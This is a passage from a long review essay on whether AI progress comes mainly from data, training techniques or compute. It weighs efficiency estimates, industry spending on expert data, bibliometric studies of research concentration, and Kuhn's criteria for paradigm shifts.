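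Despite these problems, forecasters use the estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which is about the possibility that AI systems will rapidly improve themselves, combines this figure with Erdil and Besiroglu's to set its baseline rate of progress.

### How much compute would have done alone

Ho and colleagues assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that some laboratories have better methods than others, and that they choose how much to train after seeing how well their methods work in small tests. If so, the amount of training is related to the quality of the methods, and the fit can't separate their effects.

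The error could go in either direction. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most text, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to the text and underestimates progress. If laboratories with good methods use less text because they can beat their rivals without more, the fit underestimates the effect of text and overestimates progress. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of progress of 45 percent a year. The fit gave 16.5 percent when better methods went with more text and 93 percent when they went with less, although the exact numbers depend on how much the simulated laboratories differ.

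Some evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues' estimate is too high. Experiments that hold technique fixed give an exponent for text of about 0.37, but their fit gave about 0.04. As in the example of the two models, the less that extra training seems to help, the more progress is attributed to the residual. An exponent nine times too small makes the rate of progress about nine times too fast. Correcting the whole estimate this way would reduce it from 2.7 times a year to about 12 percent a year, so nine years of estimated progress would shrink to one. Whitfill presented this only as a first pass, because the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset.

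In a later study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the effect of compute separately. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, then compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Models in the same generation were trained with the same techniques and data, so the differences between them showed how much extra compute alone raised capability. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). The best models also improved by 0.297 units a year beyond what compute could explain. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and *e* to the power 1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year.

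The estimates behind the average vary widely, from 4 times a year for Llama 2 and 5 for the first Llama generation to 20 for Llama 3.1. With margins of error, they range from 1 to 50. Llama 3.1 gives the highest figure because compute improved its models least, which leaves a larger residual. The researchers could not explain why that generation was different. They excluded distilled models, so distillation can't fully explain the high estimates.

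### From GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3

In 2026 Anson Ho, a lead author of both studies, reassessed the method in an essay for Epoch AI. The estimates he collected ranged from 1.1 to 300 times a year, including their margins of error. Some came from fitted formulas. Others came from picking a level of capability and drawing a line through the few models that reached it with less and less compute, which can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the compute, and a fivefold gain every month would compound to 244 million times a year.

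Ho still thought progress was fast, because different methods all suggested it was. His best guess was 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure was between 2 and 50. That guess covered all of training, including reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. The published estimates hardly capture that later work, because few companies reveal how much compute they spend on it.

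Ho then questioned the figure of 10 times a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, the base model for DeepSeek-R1, came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek's methods should be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2. Both models are transformers, however, and Ho doubted that mixture-of-experts and new forms of attention and position encoding could add up to a factor of a million. The slower rate of 2.7 times a year would give about 400. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the efficiency of reaching GPT-2's loss rose 700 times over the seven years to 2026, or about 2.5 times a year.

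Ho thought better data probably explained most of the million. He found Millidge's case for data persuasive, especially on synthetic data and distillation, where published figures usually omit the teacher model's compute. He also gave weight to the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that a few techniques save more compute as models grow, so scaling up alone can look like an improvement in technique.

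Neither explanation fully accounts for the gap, because studies that exclude distilled models still find fast progress, and the scale-dependent techniques, extended to 10^23 operations, give a gain of only about 2.2 times a year. Ho also noted that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data explained this more easily than scale-dependence did. But reinforcement learning on reasoning spread during the same period and would also fit that observation. The 2024 study found that most of the efficiency gain came from models getting more out of their text, as one would expect if the text had improved, but Ho discounted this finding because small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse it.

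### Scale, date and developer

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to divide the residual further. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They converted each score into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and fitted this formula:

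log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Ten times the compute raises a model's score by 0.79, so any other effect can be converted into an equivalent increase in compute. At the same compute, models from the latest period scored 0.69 higher than those from the earliest, which is equivalent to 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5 times the compute. All developers shared this progress. Compared with small developers, the effect for Microsoft was 1.41, equivalent to about 60 times the compute, and the effect for DeepSeek was 0.28, equivalent to 2.3 times.

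The formula can then break down the difference between any two models. The table compares the best models from the earliest and latest periods, and the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15 percent.

| Source of the change in log-odds | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
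| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

For the best models, the score rose from 30 to 85 percent while compute grew almost 5,000-fold, and compute alone accounts for more than the whole gain. GPT-4.5 scored lower than the formula predicts for an OpenAI model of its size, so its own effect is negative. For the small models, compute fell 50-fold while the score rose slightly, and shared progress and the developer's own methods made up the difference about equally. Mertens and colleagues concluded that compute drives progress in the best models and that better methods mainly improve smaller ones. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4.5's size, so they relied on an outside estimate, but the main result held without the models whose size was estimated.

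The paper's estimates separate compute from everything else, but they can't divide the rest between data and technique. Its "secret sauce" explicitly includes good datasets and teacher models. Microsoft was best known in this period for the Phi models, which owed much of their performance to synthetic textbooks, so its factor of 60 may mostly reflect data. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a trained 15-billion-parameter model and retraining it with the original as teacher. The compute figure for Minitron appears to cover only the retraining, so some of the 50-fold saving is compute that Nvidia had used earlier.

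Mertens and colleagues calculated compute from the numbers of parameters and tokens, so a developer who trains on more text also appears to use more compute. Whitfill's objection applies here too, because developers chose their budgets with their methods in mind. Compute, date and developer left 47 percent of the variation in scores unexplained. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

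### GPT-2 for $73

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, sorted the contents of the residual by hand. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who acknowledges that he has never trained a language model, used five groups:

- Better learning algorithms, such as new architectures and optimisers. Apart from the transformer itself and Chinchilla's proportions, he thought these had saved less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30 percent a year.
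- Techniques that let models handle very long texts. He thought these were probably very important but could not put a number on them.
- Optimisations for particular chips and training setups. These take constant work but have a ceiling, because a chip can't be more than fully busy.
- Better data, including examples written by experts and distillation.
- Changes such as human feedback, reasoning and image input, which add abilities and don't make old ones cheaper.

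Byrnes also suspected double counting in a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that algorithmic progress had reached about fourfold a year. Suppose a company buys more chips and, because they are hard to connect, can use only 40 percent of their capacity instead of the usual 60. Engineers then get it back to 60. The company could call this a 1.5-fold improvement in its algorithms, but an outsider who added that to an estimate that already counted the new chips at 60 percent would count the same gain twice.

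To check his account, Byrnes applied it to nanochat, a project in which Karpathy trains a small model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 in 2019 took 32 of Google's AI chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. Nanochat takes three hours on eight Nvidia H100s and costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggested this split:

| Source | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
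|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Optimisation | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |

Only the hardware factor has a separate source, an Epoch AI estimate that operations per dollar grow by 30 percent a year. Byrnes chose the other three to multiply to the remaining factor of 100 and agree with his account, so they can't confirm it. He gives data the largest factor because nanochat trains on FineWeb-Edu, while GPT-2 trained on pages linked from Reddit. A member of the Gundlach team made a similar calculation for an earlier replication of the largest GPT-2, which cost $672 in 2024, and got a different split. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 10, fewer operations, partly thanks to better text, for about 3, and optimisation for the remaining factor of a little over 2.

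One reader of an earlier version thought Byrnes had given too much credit to optimisation and too little to learning algorithms. From 2019 to 2025, published training runs used between 30 and 55 percent of their chips' peak capacity, so better use of the chips could hardly have improved efficiency by more than a factor of 2. Gundlach and colleagues had tested only a handful of techniques, and DeepSeek and Moonshot had published many others, including the Muon optimiser, which the reader thought gave a factor of 2 alone. Byrnes accepted some of this and raised his limit on the gain from learning algorithms from 3–5x to 10x.

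The reader also cited Gopher, DeepMind's model from 2021. It reached a given score on HellaSwag, the test of everyday common sense, with about a tenth of the compute that two open model families from 2023 needed. No single technique in DeepMind's paper obviously explains the difference, so the reader took it as a sign of many smaller ones. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training text included about twenty times as many books as theirs. Gopher was also the oldest of the three, so a formula that measures progress by release date would show two years of decline. Outsiders can't tell whether data or techniques explain the difference, because they would need to train a model with Gopher's recipe on the other models' text.

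### What laboratories pay for

What companies buy is also some evidence of what improves their models. Ho reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were each spending billions of dollars on data, including the task environments they use for reinforcement learning. Mercor, one of the larger vendors, recruits lawyers, doctors and researchers to write examples and judge models' answers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports that Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than a year earlier, and that about 91 percent came from companies that build AI models. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the experts. In November its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that investors had put in another $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

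Dwarkesh Patel thinks this spending reflects how models improve. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he described vendors advertising for people to turn old files into polished Word documents and for lawyers to draft merger papers. He thinks each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. He also doubted that models had become much better in recent years at learning from a fixed amount of data. However, contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun cut the text needed to reach a fixed loss many times over, which is evidence against that doubt, at least for small models.

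Chinese laboratories buy data in the same way. 黄 and 王 (2026), in *AI 数据公司凶猛*, an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, reported prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for one record of a user's actions and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a work task. At those prices, 10,000 records of user actions cost 10 to 30 million yuan. Buyers have begun to calculate their return by training with and without a supplier's data, and they have blacklisted suppliers whose data was a mess. Such tests, run at commercial scale, would be far better evidence than the amounts companies spend, but the companies keep the results private.

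Spending is weak evidence about what causes progress. The shortcut connections published in 2015 cost almost nothing to adopt, and every laboratory could copy them from the paper. Expert examples are a recurring expense, because a company that has bought them for legal work has to buy new ones for medicine, and harder ones as its models improve. Companies could therefore spend more on data than on technique even if technique contributed more.

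Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, compared the spending directly and reached the opposite conclusion from Patel. He argued that companies spend much more on researchers, and especially on compute for experiments, than on paying people to write or label examples. He estimated that limiting those payments to about $100 million a year at every company would slow AI progress by less than 25 percent. He also thought that Anthropic's models kept improving at mathematics and computer security even though the company didn't seem to hire many experts in either field to label data, and he inferred that skills must carry over between fields.

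Greenblatt's estimate is a judgement, and he gave no calculation for it. It also depends on where he draws the line between data and research. He counts work on filters such as FineWeb's as research, and he credits most of the improvement in task environments to better AI and to research on how to build the environments. Patel could count both as data. Cunningham and colleagues say that one of the largest unknowns in the field is how laboratories divide their research budgets among people, data, experiments and running models, and they have asked the companies to publish the breakdown.

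### Rivals a few months behind

Patel also argues from how quickly competitors catch up. Epoch AI had estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Patel reasoned that anyone can train on answers collected through a closed model's public interface, but can't get its training settings or architectural refinements that way. If those secrets were driving progress, Patel argued, rivals would find it harder to catch up than they do.

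Distillation can pass on an improvement whatever caused it. When DeepSeek trained a smaller model on R1's answers, that model picked up much of what R1 had learned through reinforcement learning. If OpenAI improved its next model by inventing a better optimiser, a rival could still copy much of the improvement by training on the model's answers. A short gap before rivals catch up therefore suggests that outputs are easy to copy, but it is weak evidence of whether the improvement came from data or technique.

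Many techniques also spread without distillation. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish detailed accounts of their methods, and Mertens and colleagues found that progress shared across developers was equivalent to 7.5 times the compute over about two years. Rapid progress of any kind makes a gap of a few months easier to explain. At Ho's best guess of 10 times a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 2.2 in four months. A rival with a little under half of the leader's compute would then be about four months behind, if it learned of the new methods reasonably soon.

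Chinese developers can also buy expert data directly. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relayed a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year to win more customers there, including Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. These purchases fit Patel's broader claim that data drives progress, but they weaken his argument from distillation, because a laboratory that can buy similar data has less need to extract it from a competitor's model.

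Ho also thought that distillation could be only part of the explanation. In a note to his Epoch AI essay, he cited the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that distillation does not fully explain why the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed.

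## Studies of the research community: papers, citations and surveys

Companies' purchases give some idea of what they value, but most of the details are private, while academic research leaves a much fuller record. Millions of papers show who worked on what, which methods and datasets they used, and whose work they cited, and many researchers will give interviews. Several groups have used these sources to study how the field changes direction. Because they observed researchers and trained no models, they can show what people focused on and rewarded, but not what made the models better.

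### Tasks, methods and datasets in language research

In *A Diachronic Analysis of Paradigm Shifts in NLP Research*, Pramanick, Hou and colleagues (2023) studied a question close to the data-or-technique one, using the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. They defined three variables to describe how a research topic changes over time. They then ran a causal discovery algorithm, which looks for a pattern of cause and effect that could explain how the variables move together, and estimated the strength of each link. Tasks, such as translation, and methods were the main drivers of research, followed by datasets. Metrics, the formulas that score a system's output, had very little effect.

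Methods therefore rank above datasets, but so do tasks, which are neither data nor techniques. The ranking also measures influence on research topics, so a method that inspires five hundred follow-up papers counts as a strong influence even if none of them improves on it. Compute is not in the ranking. If cheaper chips made certain methods and certain tasks practical at the same time, an algorithm without data on chips might infer that one had caused the other.

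Pretrained models cause a further problem, because their performance depends partly on the data they were trained on. A researcher who adapts BERT to a new task benefits from the books and Wikipedia articles that Google trained it on, but the paper will probably describe BERT as the method and name only the small dataset for the new task. A count based on such papers would credit the method with some of what that text contributed.

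Pretrained models also changed how researchers set up their tasks. *Paradigm Shift in Natural Language Processing* (2021) tracks language tasks from 2012 to 2021 and records when researchers began to solve each one with a different general approach, which it calls a paradigm. For example, a program can judge a film review by choosing between the labels "positive" and "negative", or by filling in the blank in "The film was ___". The second approach suits a model that has already learned to predict words. Switches between paradigms became more frequent over the period, especially after pretrained models appeared, because researchers reformulated their tasks to suit what those models did well. This effect of techniques on tasks is hard to see in a ranking that lists the two side by side.

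### A contest to settle an argument

Cristianini (2014) applied Kuhn's idea of exemplars to artificial intelligence by analysing the contents of the field's longest-running conference series. He argued that researchers pass on their assumptions mostly through the success stories they tell, and that a paradigm shift replaces one set of stories with another. In the most recent shift he studied, the new stories were about programs that learned from data. His article dates from just after AlexNet, so this shift is the earlier move to machine learning. The article shows that goals and expectations changed along with methods, but not whether new data or new techniques made the new successes possible.

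Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that the most important change was in how researchers judged one another's work. They interviewed 45 people, including academics, company researchers and officials who had run government programmes, and read the field's archives from the 1950s to 2021. They also analysed 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading conferences.

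In Koch and Peterson's account, early AI researchers could not agree on what they were trying to build. John McCarthy wanted machines that reasoned by formal logic, Marvin Minsky thought intelligence would emerge from many simple modules working together, and Frank Rosenblatt built networks of artificial neurons. Each group demonstrated its ideas on small puzzles, but the methods that solved them rarely worked on harder problems. The main funder, the American defence research agency DARPA, gave large grants to a few elite groups and asked for little in return. One history they quote describes programme managers judging projects partly by how nervous the speakers looked. When commercial AI products disappointed in the 1980s, funding dried up.

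In 1985 a DARPA manager, Allen Sears, proposed a different system, in which teams would compete on the same task and DARPA would score their programs by accuracy on unseen data. The winner would get the grant, but every team would have to share its methods. Sears's colleague Charles Wayne organised the first contest in 1987, on speech recognition. A team from Carnegie Mellon University entered a program built on hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, the statistical method in the first row of Wissner-Gross's table. The statistical method won narrowly that year and decisively the next, when five more teams took part.

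Wissner-Gross's table dates the hidden Markov model to 1984, but Koch and Peterson trace it to the 1960s. John Makhoul, who helped build the BBN entry, said linguists had dismissed it for years as "dumb engineering". He thought this was mainly because there had been too little computing power and digital data to train it properly. By 1987 there was more of both, and the contest produced a result that the linguists could not easily dispute. Koch and Peterson therefore add an agreed way of measuring performance as a fourth candidate alongside data, technique and compute. They think this form of benchmarking did more than any theory to end the long argument between rules and statistics.

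### How neural networks crowded out the rest

Koch and Peterson's counts of papers show that decision trees, support vector machines and Bayesian models each had a period of popularity in the 1990s and 2000s. Reviewers cared most about accuracy, but they also valued other qualities, such as whether people could understand a model's decisions. Papers often included a learning curve, so reviewers could credit a method for needing little data. Researchers later largely replaced these curves with tables of final scores. The tables show which method scored best, but not how much of its advantage depended on the amount of data.

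The number of papers on neural networks began to climb very steeply in 2013, the year after AlexNet's win. Researchers kept publishing about other methods at roughly the same rate, but because the field was growing fast, those methods' share of papers shrank. Dotan and Milli had argued that the 2012 result changed how researchers judged all models, but they did not measure the effect. These counts partly measure it by showing how suddenly researchers' attention moved, though not why.

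Koch and Peterson go further. They argue that deep learning took over because it could use large datasets and graphics chips better than its rivals could, not because of any major intellectual advance. They describe AlexNet as almost the same design as LeNet, a network from 1989, scaled up from 10,000 parameters to 60 million. They also think companies favoured scaling because it was a safe investment. A scientist at Apple told them that a real breakthrough was unpredictable, whereas with more data and computation "at least you are guaranteed" some improvement. Evidence from company spending therefore needs care, because a company may prefer data to research on technique even when the research would bring better returns on average.

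Interviews and counts of papers cannot establish why neural networks became dominant. The ImageNet results are better evidence. They support Koch and Peterson only in part, because AlexNet relied on dropout and the winning error rate kept falling after 2012 on the same images. Koch and Peterson themselves write that the transformer and training networks to predict words in ordinary text, which removed the need for human labels, later made further scaling possible.

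Their claim that there were essentially no major innovations in network design between 2017 and 2021 is better supported. Their counts stop in 2018, so the claim rests mainly on interviews and reading, but it is also supported by the Gundlach team's training experiments, in which a modern transformer was only slightly more efficient than a retro one.

Other writers agree that benchmarks mattered, but disagree about whether the result was good. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which covers the same history, describes benchmarks and large networks as reinforcing each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large networks excelled, and because the networks were hard to explain, reviewers had little besides accuracy to judge them by. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of research on AI evaluation, repeats the criticism that benchmarks suit methods whose scores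 rise reliably with scale. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* is more favourable. Machine learning researchers put test data online for everyone to use repeatedly, although statisticians had advised keeping it locked away. This worked even though the statisticians' reasoning implied it would fail, and the book counts the deep learning revolution as a triumph for benchmarks.

### Many datasets, few of them popular

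If new datasets set off breakthroughs, it matters how many new datasets researchers use. Koch, Denton and colleagues studied this in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021) with Papers With Code, a public catalogue that linked papers to the datasets and tasks they mentioned. In June 2021 the catalogue listed 4,384 datasets and more than 60,000 papers that used them. After cleaning the records, the researchers used 26,691 papers on 133 tasks from 2015 to 2020 for their main analysis.

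Koch and colleagues measured the concentration of dataset use with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Suppose 100 papers on one task each use one of four datasets. With the small-sample correction that Koch and colleagues applied, the coefficient is 0 if each dataset appears in 25 papers, 0.60 if the counts are 60, 25, 10 and 5, and 0.96 if one dataset appears in 97 papers and the others in one each.

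By 2020 the coefficient for the median task was 0.60. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that it had risen by 0.113 in five years. Concentration rose more slowly in language tasks, and under some versions of the statistical model it may not have risen there at all. Researchers also borrowed many datasets from other tasks, though less often in language research.

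| Type of task | Papers' use of datasets borrowed from other tasks | Datasets created for the task itself |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| General methods, such as transfer learning | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language | 27.4% | 76.0% |

The figures are for the median task. The first column shows how often papers used a borrowed dataset, and the second counts the datasets themselves. In the typical task, most of the available datasets were made for that task, but most papers used a dataset made for a different one. In image generation, an extreme case, only about 7.5 percent of papers tested on a dataset designed for the task. Across the whole catalogue, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

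Researchers were therefore creating many new datasets but mostly using a few established ones. Wissner-Gross left out datasets that led to nothing, and the catalogue suggests there were many of these. But it can't show how often a new dataset leads to a breakthrough, because most of its datasets were not large new sources of training data like ImageNet. The catalogue also doesn't separate papers that trained models on a dataset from those that only used it as a benchmark. Volunteers and automatic searches compiled it, so some of its links between papers and datasets are wrong, and it covers few papers from before 2015.

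Koch and colleagues suggest several reasons for the concentration. Researchers need some agreement on a benchmark to compare results. Large datasets are expensive, and some, such as medical records, are available to only a few institutions. A researcher who does well on a famous dataset can also convince reviewers more easily.

### Little credit for data work

Like Wissner-Gross, Koch and colleagues think the field undervalues careful work on datasets compared with work on algorithms. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, responded in 2021 by opening a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks. Koch and colleagues welcomed this but doubted it would be enough, because people at poorer institutions would still lack the money to build large datasets.

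The best-known evidence on this comes from interviews that Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google reported in 2021. They spoke to 53 people in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who were building AI systems for high-stakes uses, such as detecting cancer. Of these, 92 percent had experienced at least one "data cascade", an overlooked data problem that caused damage later. The paper's title quotes one interviewee's complaint that "everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work". The interviewees mostly worked with small, specialised datasets, so their experience may not apply to a company training a language model on web text.

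This evidence makes it plausible that researchers neglect data, but doesn't show that this neglect holds the field back. If journals and conferences reward new methods, researchers will write papers about methods, and methods will look influential in any study based on papers, regardless of what improved the models. Pramanick and colleagues' ranking could partly reflect these rewards.

Secrecy adds to the bias, because companies often publish an architecture but keep their training data private. Ken Harper, a vice president at a Microsoft subsidiary, told Koch and Peterson that "everyone's using the same technology from a modeling perspective" and that the differences were in the data and how companies used it for training. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made a similar point in 2017. Such remarks support Patel's view that data matters most, but they are about what gives one company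 an advantage over another. Companies may all depend on a technique that gives none of them an advantage because they all share it.

### Attention after a breakthrough

In the largest study of this kind, *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 7,180,635 English-language computer science papers published from 1990 to 2025. They picked out the ten most distinctive words from each abstract, meaning those frequent there but rare in other papers from the same year. They then calculated a Gini coefficient for each year from the number of papers that shared each word. A higher coefficient means that more of the field was writing about the same things.

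The coefficient barely changed for more than two decades, including the years after AlexNet. It then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years from 2017, when the transformer was introduced. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40 percent to more than 55 percent over the same period. Citations also became more concentrated, as their coefficient rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69.

This seems to conflict with Koch and Peterson's finding that attention changed sharply in 2013, but the two groups studied different communities. Koch and Peterson covered 14 AI conferences, while Lu and colleagues covered all of computer science, including networks, databases and security. AlexNet could have transformed AI research without much affecting computer science as a whole. The timing doesn't show that the transformer caused the narrowing. Since late 2022, for instance, many researchers have used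 language models to help write their abstracts, which could make the vocabulary more uniform. That might explain part of the later rise, but not its start in 2017.

Lu and colleagues also followed 3.7 million authors as they moved among AI, computer systems and theory. They counted 918,862 moves, and 53.8 percent of them ended in AI. If as many people had left AI as joined it, nearly half of all moves would still have ended there, so the figure is less dramatic than it looks. It still means that at least 70,000 more moves went into AI than out of it. Lu and colleagues describe the people most likely to switch as mid-career, with a peak at 31.8 years, but their formula measures age from a researcher's first publication, which would make these people quite senior.

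Lu and colleagues claim that each breakthrough uses up the ideas that the next one needs. To test this, they treated every noun in the papers' titles and abstracts as an idea. A noun counted as established if it appeared in at least ten papers in one year and again in the next, and as dead if it then fell below that standard for three years in a row. The share of new nouns jumped after AlexNet and again after the transformer, then declined each time. The number of active nouns levelled off and then fell below the growth curve they had fitted, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. They already see signs of a third decline in the current period of large language models.

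Nouns are a crude stand-in for ideas. "Transformer" referred to electrical equipment long before 2017, so this method would miss the new meaning if engineers had already used the old one in enough papers. The formula for each cycle also always includes a decline after a certain year, so it cannot represent a cycle in which ideas keep growing faster than expected. Results for the last few years are especially uncertain, because a noun qualifies only if it also appears the following year, and the data end with 2025. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the period since 2022 is too short for a definite conclusion.

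They found a similar cycle in structural biology after two advances. Cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules, is mainly a source of data on protein structures, while AlphaFold is mainly a technique. If both set off the same pattern of excitement and decline, we can't tell from the pattern which kind of advance started it.

Lu and colleagues also examined 73,089 peer reviews and found that reviewers' confidence in their own judgement fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. They suggest that the field has grown so fast that conferences struggle to find expert reviewers. All the reviews from before 2021 came from one conference, ICLR, while the later ones came from dozens of conferences and workshops, which weakens the comparison despite the large sample.

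If Lu and colleagues are right, the narrowing of the field would matter most to people who think paradigm shifts come from new techniques. A new data source can come from outside the field, as the web did, but Lu and colleagues assume that the next breakthrough will combine ideas that researchers have kept working on, as a minority did with neural networks for decades. Their study doesn't test whether a less varied field produces fewer breakthroughs, and they concede that neither citations nor peer review can reliably identify the work that will lead to the next breakthrough.

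### Asking the researchers

For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 NLP researchers of varying seniority and background, and compared their accounts with citations, authorship and wording in the ACL Anthology. The researchers described recurring cycles in the field, but also changes they considered new, including in benchmark culture and software infrastructure. The debate over data, technique and compute rarely covers software. A shared software library lets thousands of people try a new model within days of its release, so it can help a technique spread faster without improving the technique itself. Interviews with 26 people can identify a factor like this, but can't show how much it matters.

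A larger survey, for a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), collected answers from 475 people, most of them academics. In its March 2025 report, 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across most kinds of work. This suggests that most of them expected the field to need new techniques. However, the answers don't separate data from compute, since "scaling" covers both, and they concern a future goal rather than the causes of past breakthroughs. The respondents also chose to take part, and academics seldom have the money to train the largest models, so they have less direct experience of scaling than people at the companies that rely on it.

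## Do these changes meet Kuhn's criteria?

Most researchers in the AAAI survey doubted that scaling alone would produce general intelligence, so they expected something new. People often call that a new paradigm, but Kuhn required more than novelty. One can check a change in machine learning against five parts of his account: an exemplar that the community accepted, an anomaly in the old approach, a crisis, a lasting change in what researchers considered a good problem, and incommensurability between the old and new approaches.

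The five criteria aren't equally important. Kuhn did not require a crisis, so the lack of one is only weak evidence against a paradigm shift. But a change that left the old solutions and standards in place would be normal science, no matter how much it improved models.

*The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) uses Kuhn's scheme to divide the field's history into four paradigms: expert systems, machine learning, deep learning and "general intelligence", Dhar's name for large pretrained models. The table compares the three shifts between them, and the later move to reinforcement learning with verifiers, with Kuhn's criteria.

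| Criterion | Hand-written rules to statistical learning | Hand-designed features to deep learning | Single-task training to pretrained models | Reinforcement learning with verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted exemplar | Yes: the speech recognisers that won DARPA's contests | Yes: AlexNet's win on ImageNet | Yes: BERT, then GPT-3 | Yes: o1, then DeepSeek-R1 |
| Anomaly | Partly: rule systems became brittle, but writing more rules always looked like a remedy | Yes, but it appeared together with the new approach | Partly: models did tasks that nobody had trained them for | No clear case |
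| Crisis | Arguably: progress stalled and rival approaches multiplied | No: the older methods were still improving | No | No |
| Lasting change in good problems | Yes: from writing knowledge down to predicting unseen examples | Yes: from designing features to designing and enlarging networks | Yes: from one model per task to one model for many | Partly: problems with checkable answers became more valuable |
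| Incommensurability | Strong: the sides disagreed about whether accuracy without explanation was progress | Moderate: they shared a test but disagreed about what it was worth | Moderate: they had no agreed way to count the pretraining text | Weak: the models and tests stayed much the same |

### Writing knowledge down

Expert systems are a better candidate for a Kuhnian paradigm than most of what followed because they came with a theory of intelligence. They stored knowledge as IF/THEN rules, which programmers wrote after interviewing specialists, and a separate inference engine chose which rules to apply. An early expert system, Mycin, diagnosed blood infections. In one of Dhar's examples, a patient looks unusually pale, and the program finds a rule that links pallor to excess bilirubin (a pigment in the blood) and proposes this as the cause. The design followed psychologists' picture of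 human memory, with the rules as long-term memory and the patient's symptoms as short-term memory.

Dhar blames the decline of expert systems on the difficulty of getting knowledge out of experts, which could take years or decades. The rules also handled uncertainty badly, and large systems made common-sense mistakes. These failures were not obviously anomalies in Kuhn's sense, because researchers who found a missing rule could add it. The CYC project tried to write down common sense, but it did not work as its designers had hoped. Adding rules in this way resembles the patching that Kuhn described among the phlogiston chemists.

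Kuhn also listed the symptoms of a crisis, and *Philosophical Aspects in Pattern Recognition Research* (Scantamburlo, 2014) quotes them. They include competing versions of the theory, a willingness to try anything, open discontent, and a turn to philosophy and fundamentals. Artificial intelligence showed at least the first two by the late 1980s. Some researchers rebuilt expert knowledge on probability theory, some went back to neural networks, and others wrote programs that learned the rules from databases. The loss of funding is weaker evidence of a crisis, since funders can also leave when products disappoint customers.

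The new approach also changed the standard of success. As Dhar notes, accurate prediction became the test of knowledge in machine learning. An expert system could show which rules had led to a diagnosis, but a statistical speech recogniser could only output its best guess at the words. This gave linguists less of an explanation of how speech works, much as chemists lost an explanation of why metals are alike when they gave up phlogiston.

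The main doubt about this case is whether there was an old paradigm to overthrow. In Koch and Peterson's history, McCarthy, Minsky and Rosenblatt never agreed on what they were building, and Kuhn thought that a field with such rival schools had not yet acquired a paradigm. If so, the speech contests gave artificial intelligence its first paradigm. The answer probably depends on which community we consider. People who built expert systems shared model solutions and had to give them up, while AI researchers as a whole shared little.

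### The network that researchers had ruled out

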